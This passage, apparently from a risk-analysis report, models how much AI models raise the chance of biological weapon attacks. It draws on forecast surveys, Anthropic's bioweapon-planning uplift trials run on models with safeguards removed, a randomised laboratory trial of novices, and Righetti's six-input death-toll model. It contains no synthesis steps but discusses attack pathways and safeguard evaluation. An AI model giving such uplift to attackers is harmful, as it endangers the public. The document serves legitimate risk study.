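Those who think motive limits the number of attacks reply that few people want to kill indiscriminately, however easy it becomes. Most terrorists seek attention for a cause, and bombs and assassinations achieve that more easily. An epidemic would also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have increased either group's interest in biological attacks. By Righetti's estimate, tens of thousands of people could already make a biological weapon, yet hardly any are known to have tried.

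Suicide and hijacking offer some evidence about what people do when a method becomes harder to use. In England and Wales, suicides fell from about 5,700 in 1963 to 3,700 in 1975 as suppliers replaced poisonous household gas, until then the most common method. Many people who lost the easy method evidently did not use another. Terrorists responded differently when US airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. The hijacking evidence deserves more weight here because hijacking, like terrorism with new weapons, is planned political violence. It suggests that motive largely determines whether a committed group attacks, while ease affects which weapon it uses. Aum, for example, turned to nerve gas when its biological weapons failed.

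For a risk model, the relevant figure is the number of attempts with the more dangerous weapon. That number can rise even if terrorism as a whole does not, because terrorists may switch from other weapons. People sometimes dismiss this substitution because the terrorist would have attacked anyway, but that would matter only if the weapons did similar damage. If somebody who would have killed ten people with a bomb instead causes an epidemic that kills 100,000, the number of attacks stays the same and 99,990 more people die.

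It seems reasonable to assume that attempts would rise somewhat as success becomes easier, but no study shows by how much. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, think technologies that make weapons easier to acquire could raise the threat, but they warn officials against exaggerating it. Righetti allows for a modest rise by doubling the rate for science graduates in his AI scenario.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

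Analysts who lack data often ask experts for forecasts, and the periods covered by some old forecasts have now ended. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent 132 security specialists a questionnaire asking for the probability of four kinds of attack anywhere in the world. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains the answers of the 85 who replied, among them former cabinet members and weapons inspectors.

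| Attack | Median, next 5 years | Median, next 10 years | Average, next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological, with numerous deaths | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical, with numerous deaths | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

By 2015 nobody had carried out a nuclear attack, contaminated a large part of a city or killed numerous people with a biological weapon. The chemical question is harder to score because it included no threshold for "numerous" deaths.

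A forecast of 10 percent is not wrong just because no attack happens, since that is the expected outcome nine times out of ten. Arms Control Wonk (2009) overlooked this when it joked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. Lugar put the combined risk of some attack over ten years at up to 70 percent, which left at least a 30 percent chance of none. A sceptic who had put the combined risk at 3 percent would have given that outcome a 97 percent chance. The decade without an attack therefore favours the sceptic's estimate over the panel's by about three to one, which is enough to lower trust in the panel's estimates but not to discard them. It did refute the four respondents who were certain that a nuclear attack would happen.

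The disagreement among respondents is a bigger problem for anyone setting a limit. Asked for the probability of a biological attack within ten years, three people answered below 4 percent and four answered 97 percent or more. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15 percent over both five and ten years, which would imply no risk in the second five years, although slightly different groups answered the two questions. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) re-examined the survey and traced how later documents used it. According to one document it quotes, most answers on a nuclear attack lay between 10 and 50 percent, and the top of this range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom.

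A forecast can also be too vague to score, so its scope needs to be as precise as a risk threshold's. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). The forecast came true if any chemical attack counts, but not if it meant an attack that killed thousands. Even in that case, the commission could still say that the world had acted decisively.

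### Cyber crime has many attempts and few reports

Criminal cyberattacks are so frequent that analysts can estimate their rate without priors or comparisons with assassins. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 3,000 ransomware complaints in 2024. But many victims do not report attacks, to protect their reputation or because they have paid the ransom. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware group in 2022, it found that only about a fifth of the group's victims had contacted law enforcement. If that share held for all ransomware, the 2024 complaints would imply about 15,000 attacks.

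Hive was one group, and the share may differ for others, but this kind of evidence can be used to correct an estimate, and nothing yet allows the same for biological attacks. Losses need correcting as well. If large companies report more often than small ones, the average reported loss is too high, and multiplying it by the corrected number of attacks would overstate the total harm. Complaints also mostly come from attacks that did some damage. Filters block vast numbers of phishing messages that nobody reports, so the attempt rate and the chance of success depend on what the analyst counts as an attempt. If criminals send a million messages and break into 100 firms, the analyst can record a million attempts with a success rate of one in 10,000, or count each targeted firm once and get a much higher success rate. Either definition works in the basic equation, provided the attempt rate and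 the success rate both use it.

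## Measuring how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success

Nobody can run a trial of real attacks, so analysts test parts of an attack and combine the results. The method of combining the results matters as much as the tests, because a large gain on one part can leave the whole attack almost as unlikely to succeed as before.

### The chain of steps

An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every necessary step. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second after the first, and so on, then:

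*probability of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

The table applies this to a hypothetical attack with four steps. One model makes planning certain to succeed, and another helps only with laboratory work.

| Step | Without AI | Perfect help with planning | Strong help in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Obtaining materials | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Laboratory work | 2% | 2% | 20% |
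| Using the weapon | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Whole attack | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% |

The perfect planner doubles the attacker's chance, but only from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250. Even a model that made every step except laboratory work certain would raise the total only to 2 percent, because laboratory work has a 2 percent chance of success and an attack cannot be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. Help with a step can multiply the total by at most one divided by that step's starting probability, so by at most 2 for planning and 50 for laboratory work. An analyst therefore cannot tell how much the uplift on a step matters without knowing the step's starting probability.

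Modest help with every step compounds. A model that raised the chance of success at each of the four steps by 50% would multiply the attacker's overall chance by about five (1.5⁴).

Multiplying results from separate tests is an easy way to misuse the formula. Suppose a tenth of volunteers complete one task and a tenth complete another. Multiplying gives a 1 percent chance of completing both, but if the same skilled people succeed each time, as many as 10 percent will complete both. Following the same people through the whole sequence avoids this error.

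Attackers can also try again. Someone with a 10 percent chance per try has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. If AI doubles the chance per try, the chance over ten tries rises to 89 percent, only 1.4 times as high. The uplift measured in a trial therefore depends on how many tries participants have time to make, and AI may mostly help a patient attacker succeed sooner.

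### From quiz questions to laboratory benches

Tests of AI and biology differ in how much of the chain they cover.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Whether a model answers expert questions correctly | The person using the model, and all physical work |
| Agent task | Whether a model completes a long computer task by itself | The person, and all physical work |
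| Planning trial | Whether people write better plans with a model | Carrying out the plan |
| Laboratory trial | Whether people complete physical tasks with a model | Obtaining materials in secret, and using the weapon |

Question benchmarks are cheap and easy to compare, but models have outgrown many of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, specialists average 22.1 percent on questions in their own fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a score of 47.7 percent. In Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, the authors point out that such scores are more informative when they are low. A model that fails the questions probably adds little risk, whereas a high score could mean a great deal or very little. (Benchmark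 scores play a larger part in risk models of cyberattacks, where the tests look more like the real thing.)

Agent tasks require a model to carry a job through several stages. For its long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as reassuring and one above 80 percent as a sign that stricter safeguards are needed. Claude Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one of them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model. In another of the company's tests, a design had to meet two requirements. Every model met one, but none met both, so adding up partial successes would have given the wrong answer.

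A model's own score is also weak evidence of how much a beginner can achieve with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with access to language models and novices with only the internet on computer-based biology tasks. Accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and over 17 percent with language models. The paper reports this as a 4.16-fold increase, which is apparently a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The ratio of the two success rates is about 3.4, so multiplying a success rate by the odds ratio would overstate the gain.

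Novices with AI models did no better on one long virology task, scoring 53 percent compared with 58 percent for novices without them. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information.

### Anthropic's planning trial

In a trial Anthropic published in May 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

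Control participants averaged 25 percent, those with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and those with the more capable Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Anthropic divided each Claude group's average by the control average and reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All participants made critical errors.

Few other developers had published anything similar. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for Anthropic and none for six other companies, although Meta had run a text-based trial for its earlier Llama 3 model.

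Anthropic compared the results with two numerical levels. Its threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. These levels are probably the nearest thing to a derived capability threshold that any company has used, because they turn a judgment about acceptable risk into numbers that can be compared with trial results.

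Anthropic did not publish the calculation and says only that its best estimates of how test results translate into real uplift "rely on a probabilistic model". *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company withholds details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts at misuse.

If the number of attempts and the damage per successful attack stay the same, accepting a ratio of 2.8 means accepting extra harm equal to 1.8 times the baseline. Outsiders cannot work out the tolerable level of harm from that ratio alone, because they do not know what baseline Anthropic assumed or whether it used a more complicated model, such as one in which attempts also rise.

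Claude Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of safeguards, because the result was close enough that the company could not rule out the need for them. Outside experts who questioned the model had also reported substantially increased risk in parts of the weapons pathway. This caution was reasonable because the groups were small. Anthropic gives a figure of 13 points alongside both averages. If that is how much scores typically varied between participants, each average is uncertain by about 4 points. Shifting the two averages by that much in opposite directions gives a ratio between 2.0 and 3.2.

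### Why plan scores do not count attacks

Ho and Berg object that readers cannot tell where the two levels came from. They also point out that the control group scored 25 percent, so the upper level, an uplift of 5 times, would require a score of 125 percent. No model could have reached it unless the rubric allowed scores above 100. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, which may refer to the 80 percent average score it had set as a warning sign in an earlier trial. A score of 80 percent would be an uplift of only 3.2 times over the control group.

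Anthropic originally defined the two levels for a "real-world" trial, in the system card for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then adopted similar levels for text-based trials to be conservative. It reasoned that writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, since a real attacker also needs practical skill, materials and persistence. The lower level is therefore cautious only if a gain in plan scores overstates the gain in successful attacks.

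The ratio between two scores could easily understate how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, and the score is the chance of getting each one right. Someone who scores 25 percent gets all ten right about once in a million tries, while someone who scores 63 percent does so about once in 100. The second score is 2.5 times the first, but the chance of a flawless plan is about 10,000 times higher.

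The gain in successful attacks could also be zero if every plan in both groups would fail. One fatal mistake is enough to make a plan fail, however good the rest of it is. In the trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one participant scored 91 percent, yet even the best plan written with the model's help contained mistakes that would have caused failure. A flawless plan may still be useless to someone who cannot do the laboratory work.

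Grading adds another source of error. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then 1.53 times for the same model under an updated rubric. That change was larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4's result and the lower level.

The ratio also depends on how well the control group does. In a later trial, Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level expertise to write a detailed laboratory protocol, with or without Claude Opus 4.5. It had decided beforehand that an uplift above 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important signal. The measured uplift was 1.97 times, with an average of 5.8 critical failures. Participants had four days, up from two in the Claude Opus 4 trial, and the extra time raised the control group's average score from about 27 to 34 percent. Anthropic considers both thresholds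 highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, but it also warns that written protocols may correlate poorly with real execution.

The share of plans without a fatal error would be more useful for a risk model than an average score, because it is a probability and can be used directly in the model's chain of probabilities. So far, no plan in trials of novices has been free of fatal errors. With ten people in a group, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 percent, so a company would need many more participants to learn much from a count of zero.

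### Physical work and the dispute over tacit knowledge

More broadly, Ho and Berg criticise company tests for leaving out the obstacles sceptics care about most, such as tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to arrange secretly. They conclude that the existing tests are not strong evidence that AI lets amateurs build biological weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

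Anthropic concedes much of this in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" and argues that they show a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. It also ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. Participants who had Claude did no better than the others, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be a smaller barrier than many believed.

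In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can acquire some difficult skills alone, though chemistry and virology require different skills.

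### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Anthropic helped fund a much larger experiment through the Frontier Model Forum. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti, describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The first group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

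Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks that together represented a longer virology workflow, and could try each as often as they liked. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

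The main outcome, set in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) did so, a ratio of 0.79. Because so few people succeeded, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The researchers had planned for far more successes. They assumed that 18.8 percent of participants would finish without models and 40.4 percent with them, while a panel of specialists and forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. By either estimate, models would slightly more than double the success rate. Given the internet group's observed success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

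Righetti proposes a threshold of ten extra people in every hundred completing a laboratory task. The trial could not quite rule out an effect of that size, because applying the top of the interval to the internet group's rate gives about 17 percent, an increase of almost 11 percentage points. The trial also tested people with less training and less time than his threshold assumes.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the effect is positive. The group with language models was also ahead of the other group at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

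Models seemed to help most with growing cells. In the group with models, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group with only the internet, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers had expected this task to be hard for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half succeeded without models. Models were less useful for a task that required exact details, which they often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

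People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the group never uploaded an image to a model. An attacker who was better at using AI, or who had more than eight weeks, might gain more. But the trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst case.

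### Putting a trial result into the chain

An analyst can apply the laboratory trial's ratio to one link of an attack. In the invented attack above, multiplying the chance of laboratory success by 1.42 raises it from 2 to 2.8 percent and the whole attack's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.28 percent. With one attempt a year and 100,000 deaths per success, expected deaths rise from 200 to 284 a year. Across the trial's interval, the change ranges from 52 fewer deaths a year to 324 more. A tolerable increase of 25 deaths a year falls within that range, so an analyst could not tell from the trial alone whether the model was acceptable.

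The answer also depends on whether laboratory work counts as one step or several. If it consisted of five tasks and the model improved each by 1.42 times, the combined uplift would be 5.8 times. If the estimate's error were the same for every task, the interval would run from 0.2 to more than 120. The trial gives some reason to doubt that gains multiply this way, because the estimated uplift for completing all three core tasks together was 1.32 times, slightly below the figure for a single typical task. Where a trial measures a whole sequence, analysts should use that result instead of multiplying the parts.

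The trial's estimate applies to the models of mid-2025, and there appears to be no published laboratory trial with models released in 2026. Anthropic ran a planning trial with Claude Mythos Preview that year. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's findings, the model could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace a specialist. MCNAIR notes in an outside review that Anthropic's assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Anthropic's work concerned whether a model could stand in for rare expertise on a well-resourced team, so the results do not change the estimate for novices.

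Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the risk that individuals or small groups will use its models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". An analyst who wants a probability for the chain still has to start from the 2025 trial and guess how much newer models have changed it.

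## Published models of biological misuse

In his 2025 report for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Righetti starts from the result of a laboratory trial and works out how many deaths a year it implies. He found only a few earlier attempts to do this. He publishes his inputs and most of the evidence behind them, so readers can redo the arithmetic and see where it depends on judgment.

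In Righetti's scenario, a lone actor makes and releases a virus. A lone actor is one person or a group of up to five who take no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose lone actors because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He leaves out larger groups, states and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so he suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

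### The six inputs

The model multiplies six numbers:

*deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups of people worldwide who could afford the equipment: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For the second group, he multiplied the 435,000 people who finish such a degree in the United States each year by 25 year-groups, by the 60 percent who could pay, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The product is about 23 million, which he rounded to 20 million.

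Laboratory success is the chance that somebody could make a virus of a set difficulty in a working laboratory, given the effort they would put in. Righetti estimates that of the people who would spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. In a survey, the typical specialist gave a science graduate a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months and 7 percent after twelve. Combining the two sets of figures gives an overall chance of roughly 1 percent for graduates and 11 percent for doctorate-holders. Rose and colleagues (2024), drawing on 12 other experts, had estimated 55 to 75 percent for highly skilled individuals and at most 5 percent for novices. Righetti settled on 20 percent for doctorate-holders and 1 percent for graduates.

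Nearly two-thirds of the graduates' predicted successes come from people who persist for at least a year, which few would do. Righetti concludes that AI would add much risk only if it sped novices up a lot within their first three to six months.

Operational success is the chance that somebody who can do the laboratory work would also manage the practical side of an attack. In a database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents succeeded, or 21 percent. Righetti raised the figure, reasoning that anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably unusually able. One of his reviewers disagreed, writing that "the person who handles the science may be terrible at operational security issues".

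The attempt rates come mainly from the sparse historical record and from comparisons with other kinds of violence. They are 0.3 per million people a year for doctorate-holders, 0.03 for graduates and 0.01 for everyone else.

Righetti estimated the chance that a release causes an epidemic by multiplying a 40 percent chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50 percent chance that the attacker would choose it, and an 80 percent chance that it would then spread. The product is 16 percent, which he rounded up to 20. This is the hardest of his inputs for outsiders to check, because it rests largely on private conversations with experts and he withholds the details for security reasons. The survey didn't settle the estimate, since respondents split into two camps over whether such a design exists.

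### Reproducing the 0.15 percent

Righetti's central values for a world without further help from AI give these results:

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Capable people | Attempts per million a year | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 | 0.3 | 0.0059 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
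| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 26% | 52,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The model gives a total of 0.0079 attacks a year, or one every 126 years. If one in five attacks causes an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.16 percent. Righetti reports 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. People with doctorates make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but carry out about three-quarters of the attacks.

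His results tables confusingly label the operational figures as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". If that were right, 35 percent of doctorate-holders and 74 percent of everyone else would get through. The baseline would hardly change, at 0.18 percent, because fewer attacks by doctorate-holders would offset more by the other groups. The headline figure alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the label is correct.

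Righetti's AI scenario shows that the label on his figures is a mistake and that they are the share of people who get through. If the label were correct, the yearly probability would be about 2.7 percent and more than three million people would be capable of an attack, but he reports 1.05 percent and 981,000 people. His text also says that doctorate-holders are better at the practical side. He gives the figure for graduates as 26 percent in the results tables, 33 percent in the summary and 50 percent in the text. The reported results fit 26 percent best.

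### What changes with AI

Righetti's main AI scenario assumes that two trials have found strong effects. The first is the laboratory trial behind his threshold of ten extra successes per hundred science graduates. It would have 100 participants, with a control group using the internet and AI of roughly 2023 quality. In the second, graduates with AI write attack plans that judges rate 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in an earlier RAND trial.

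He takes one new input from the laboratory trial, a success rate of 11 percent for graduates instead of 1. He also assumes that AI would double the laboratory success rate of doctorate-holders and raise everyone else's tenfold, and that attempt rates would double in the two less skilled groups. He leaves operational success unchanged. AI would help with planning, but the newly capable people would be less exceptional than those who could already do the laboratory work, and he assumes that these effects cancel out.

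| Group | Laboratory success | Capable people | Attempts per million a year | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 40% | 39,000 | 0.3 | 0.0117 |
| Science graduates | 11% | 572,000 | 0.06 | 0.0343 |
| Others | 1% | 520,000 | 0.02 | 0.0104 |

This comes to one attack every 18 years and a 1.13 percent chance of an epidemic each year. Righetti reports 1.05 percent, with an interval from 0.15 to 12.75 percent. In his simulation, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than doctorate-holders. Graduates now account for about 60 percent of the attacks.

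Only part of the increase follows from the laboratory trial. If AI changed only the graduates' success rate, the hand calculation would give 0.47 percent, about a third of the way from the baseline to the full result. The rest depends on the assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and that more people would try, neither of which a trial of science graduates can test. In Righetti's own checks, deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 percent, but exceed 100,000 if one graduate in a million also tries each year.

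The trial result can still be converted into expected deaths. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, each one-percentage-point increase in the share of graduates who could do the laboratory work adds about 780 expected deaths a year. A tolerable increase of 25 deaths a year would therefore allow about three additional graduates in 10,000, a difference far too small for any trial to detect.

### Why the reported deaths are half the product

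Multiplying the hand-calculated probabilities by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it. Righetti reports 2,000 (146 to 35,000) without AI and 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) with it.

This is probably because he mixes two kinds of average. He runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times, and reports the median outcome, the value that half of the outcomes exceed. But 2.5 million is a mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. Righetti's range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the distribution is lognormal, a common shape for quantities with a few very large values, its median is one million and its mean about 2.7 million. Using one million instead of 2.5 million gives about 1,600 and 11,000 deaths a year, slightly below the reported figures.

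Righetti calls his results expected deaths, which are means, but the figures he reports are medians. Judging by the width of his intervals, the means would be roughly four times as high, or about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. The increase due to AI would then be about 50,000, compared with the 12,000 he reports. Anyone who compares the published figures with a limit on expected deaths will therefore underestimate the risk implied by his model's inputs.

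### How deadly an epidemic would be

Nobody has deliberately started an epidemic of this kind, so Righetti uses the severity of natural ones. He relies mainly on Marani and colleagues (2021), who studied epidemics since 1600 and found that their sizes follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. He takes an average of 2.2 million deaths a year while an epidemic lasts from their work. Glennerster and colleagues used only modern data and excluded the possibility of a billion deaths, which lowered the average to 1.5 million. Righetti doubles both figures, assuming that an epidemic lasts two years. Fan and colleagues (2016) studied twentieth-century pandemics and estimated about 20 million deaths per pandemic.

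Apart from that last estimate, most of the averages he compares are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore comes from events with very few historical examples. Righetti's own range is more cautious, from 100,000 deaths to slightly fewer than COVID-19 caused. Even then the tail raises the average considerably, and his guidance for reviewers showed that a lognormal curve with this range averages 2.7 million deaths, or 1.7 million if it stops at 10 million.

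Using natural epidemics to estimate the death toll of a human-caused one could give a figure that is too high or too low, because an attacker might settle for whichever virus is easiest to make or might look for a deadly one. Forecasters in the survey thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data imply.

Severity also accounts for most of the increase in deaths in Righetti's worse scenario, in which AI helps people both identify and make a virus that could cause an epidemic. He raises the chance of an epidemic from 20 to 30 percent and the average toll from 2.5 million to 10 million, with an upper end of 100 million. The yearly probability rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 percent, but deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, with an interval from 4,000 to 985,000. No trial of novices would measure the assumed death toll.

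Righetti argues for safeguards aimed at misuse, weighed against other public health priorities, and does not conclude that such numbers call for a ban. One reference point he gave his reviewers is a 1 percent yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, or 300,000 expected deaths a year. He also says that both AI scenarios meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a conclusion he reaches partly by converting the deaths into dollars. But any epidemic in his model would kill enough people to meet that definition even without AI.

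### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked 11 people to check the model in March and April 2025. Six were specialists in fields such as biosecurity and biostatistics, whom he chose partly for their differing published views. The other five were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. They all read a draft that included his estimates and gave their own range for each input. After seeing what the model implied, they made a final estimate, which could differ from the model's. They could then revise their answers after seeing the group's.

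| Estimate (medians) | Yearly epidemic probability without AI | With AI | Deaths a year without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The six specialists | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Righetti describes these medians as similar to his, which is fair given that everyone's intervals span several orders of magnitude. But a capability threshold depends on the increase due to AI, and the estimates of that increase differ more. Subtracting the median without AI from the median with AI gives 12,000 extra deaths a year for Righetti, 6,000 for the whole panel and 2,000 for the specialists. A limit of 5,000 extra deaths a year would therefore rule out the model on Righetti's and the whole panel's estimates but allow it on the specialists'.

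The reviewers' written comments partly explain the difference. Three reviewers did not want to raise the attempt rates in response to AI, and one of them called doing so too speculative. Another thought the cost of equipment and materials would limit the risk. One did not believe AI would solve the technical problems for a lone actor. Another expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people do.

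One reviewer expected a biologist with a doctorate to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as a science graduate, but Righetti uses the same death toll for everyone. If the reviewer is right, almost all deaths come from doctorate-holders, whose laboratory success AI only doubles in the scenario, so total deaths would about double instead of rising sevenfold. This objection seems the most damaging to a threshold based on trials of novices, though accepting it would not change the estimated number of capable people or the estimated probability of an epidemic.

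Righetti's summary on GovAI's web page puts the rise in probability at 0.1 to 0.6 percent and the harm at about 10,000 deaths a year. These probabilities match his reviewers' medians but not the report's main result.

### A survey of 68 forecasts

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) directly asked 46 specialists and 22 forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if AI reached certain abilities. The same survey supplied Righetti with estimates of laboratory success and attempt rates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, 78 percent of the specialists had doctorates and 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

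The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 percent a year. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. The top forecasters gave similar answers overall.

The specialists attached slightly less risk to AI enabling half of all non-experts to do the physical work than to AI scoring highly on a written test, though the first would be a much greater change. They may have treated an early high score as a sign that AI was improving quickly in other ways too. If so, 1.5 percent is their estimate of the risk in a world where such a score arrives early, and does not measure how much risk the tested ability adds.

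Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median forecast implies that the yearly risk without further safeguards is already about five times the baseline. However, in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the leading models of summer 2025 gave novices no clear advantage, so a high test score may be a weaker sign of danger than the specialists assumed.

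The survey also asked about safeguards. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts, the specialists' median fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if two conditions held, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. AI companies would have to keep their models' weights private and block attempts to bypass their safeguards, and major economies would have to require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The estimate assumes that governments enforce the screening, and the protection would weaken if any developer published the weights of an equally capable model.

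### Why the estimates disagree

The two studies give similar probabilities for different events. Righetti counts epidemics started by lone actors that cause more than 10,000 deaths. The survey covers any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, including those from laboratory accidents and attacks by larger groups. The survey's wider range of causes raises its figure, while its higher death threshold lowers it. Righetti thinks laboratory accidents explain part of the gap between his 0.15 percent and the survey's 0.3 percent.

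Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Righetti is an author of both studies. He used the survey's answers for some of his inputs and recruited his five forecasters from its strongest participants. He did not know the survey's overall risk estimate when he made his own, and the 11 reviewers were free to depart from the model. Even so, if the survey's participants shared a mistaken belief, for instance about how hard the laboratory work is, it would affect both results.

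Others estimate the final probability without a chain of steps. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on a tournament in which 170 people, half superforecasters and half specialists, forecast long-run risks, debated their forecasts in groups and then revised them. The paper treats the results as the best available estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe. However, the superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and long-run forecasts are much harder to score. A single probability of catastrophe also has no variable for what an AI model can do, so it can't be used to derive a capability threshold.

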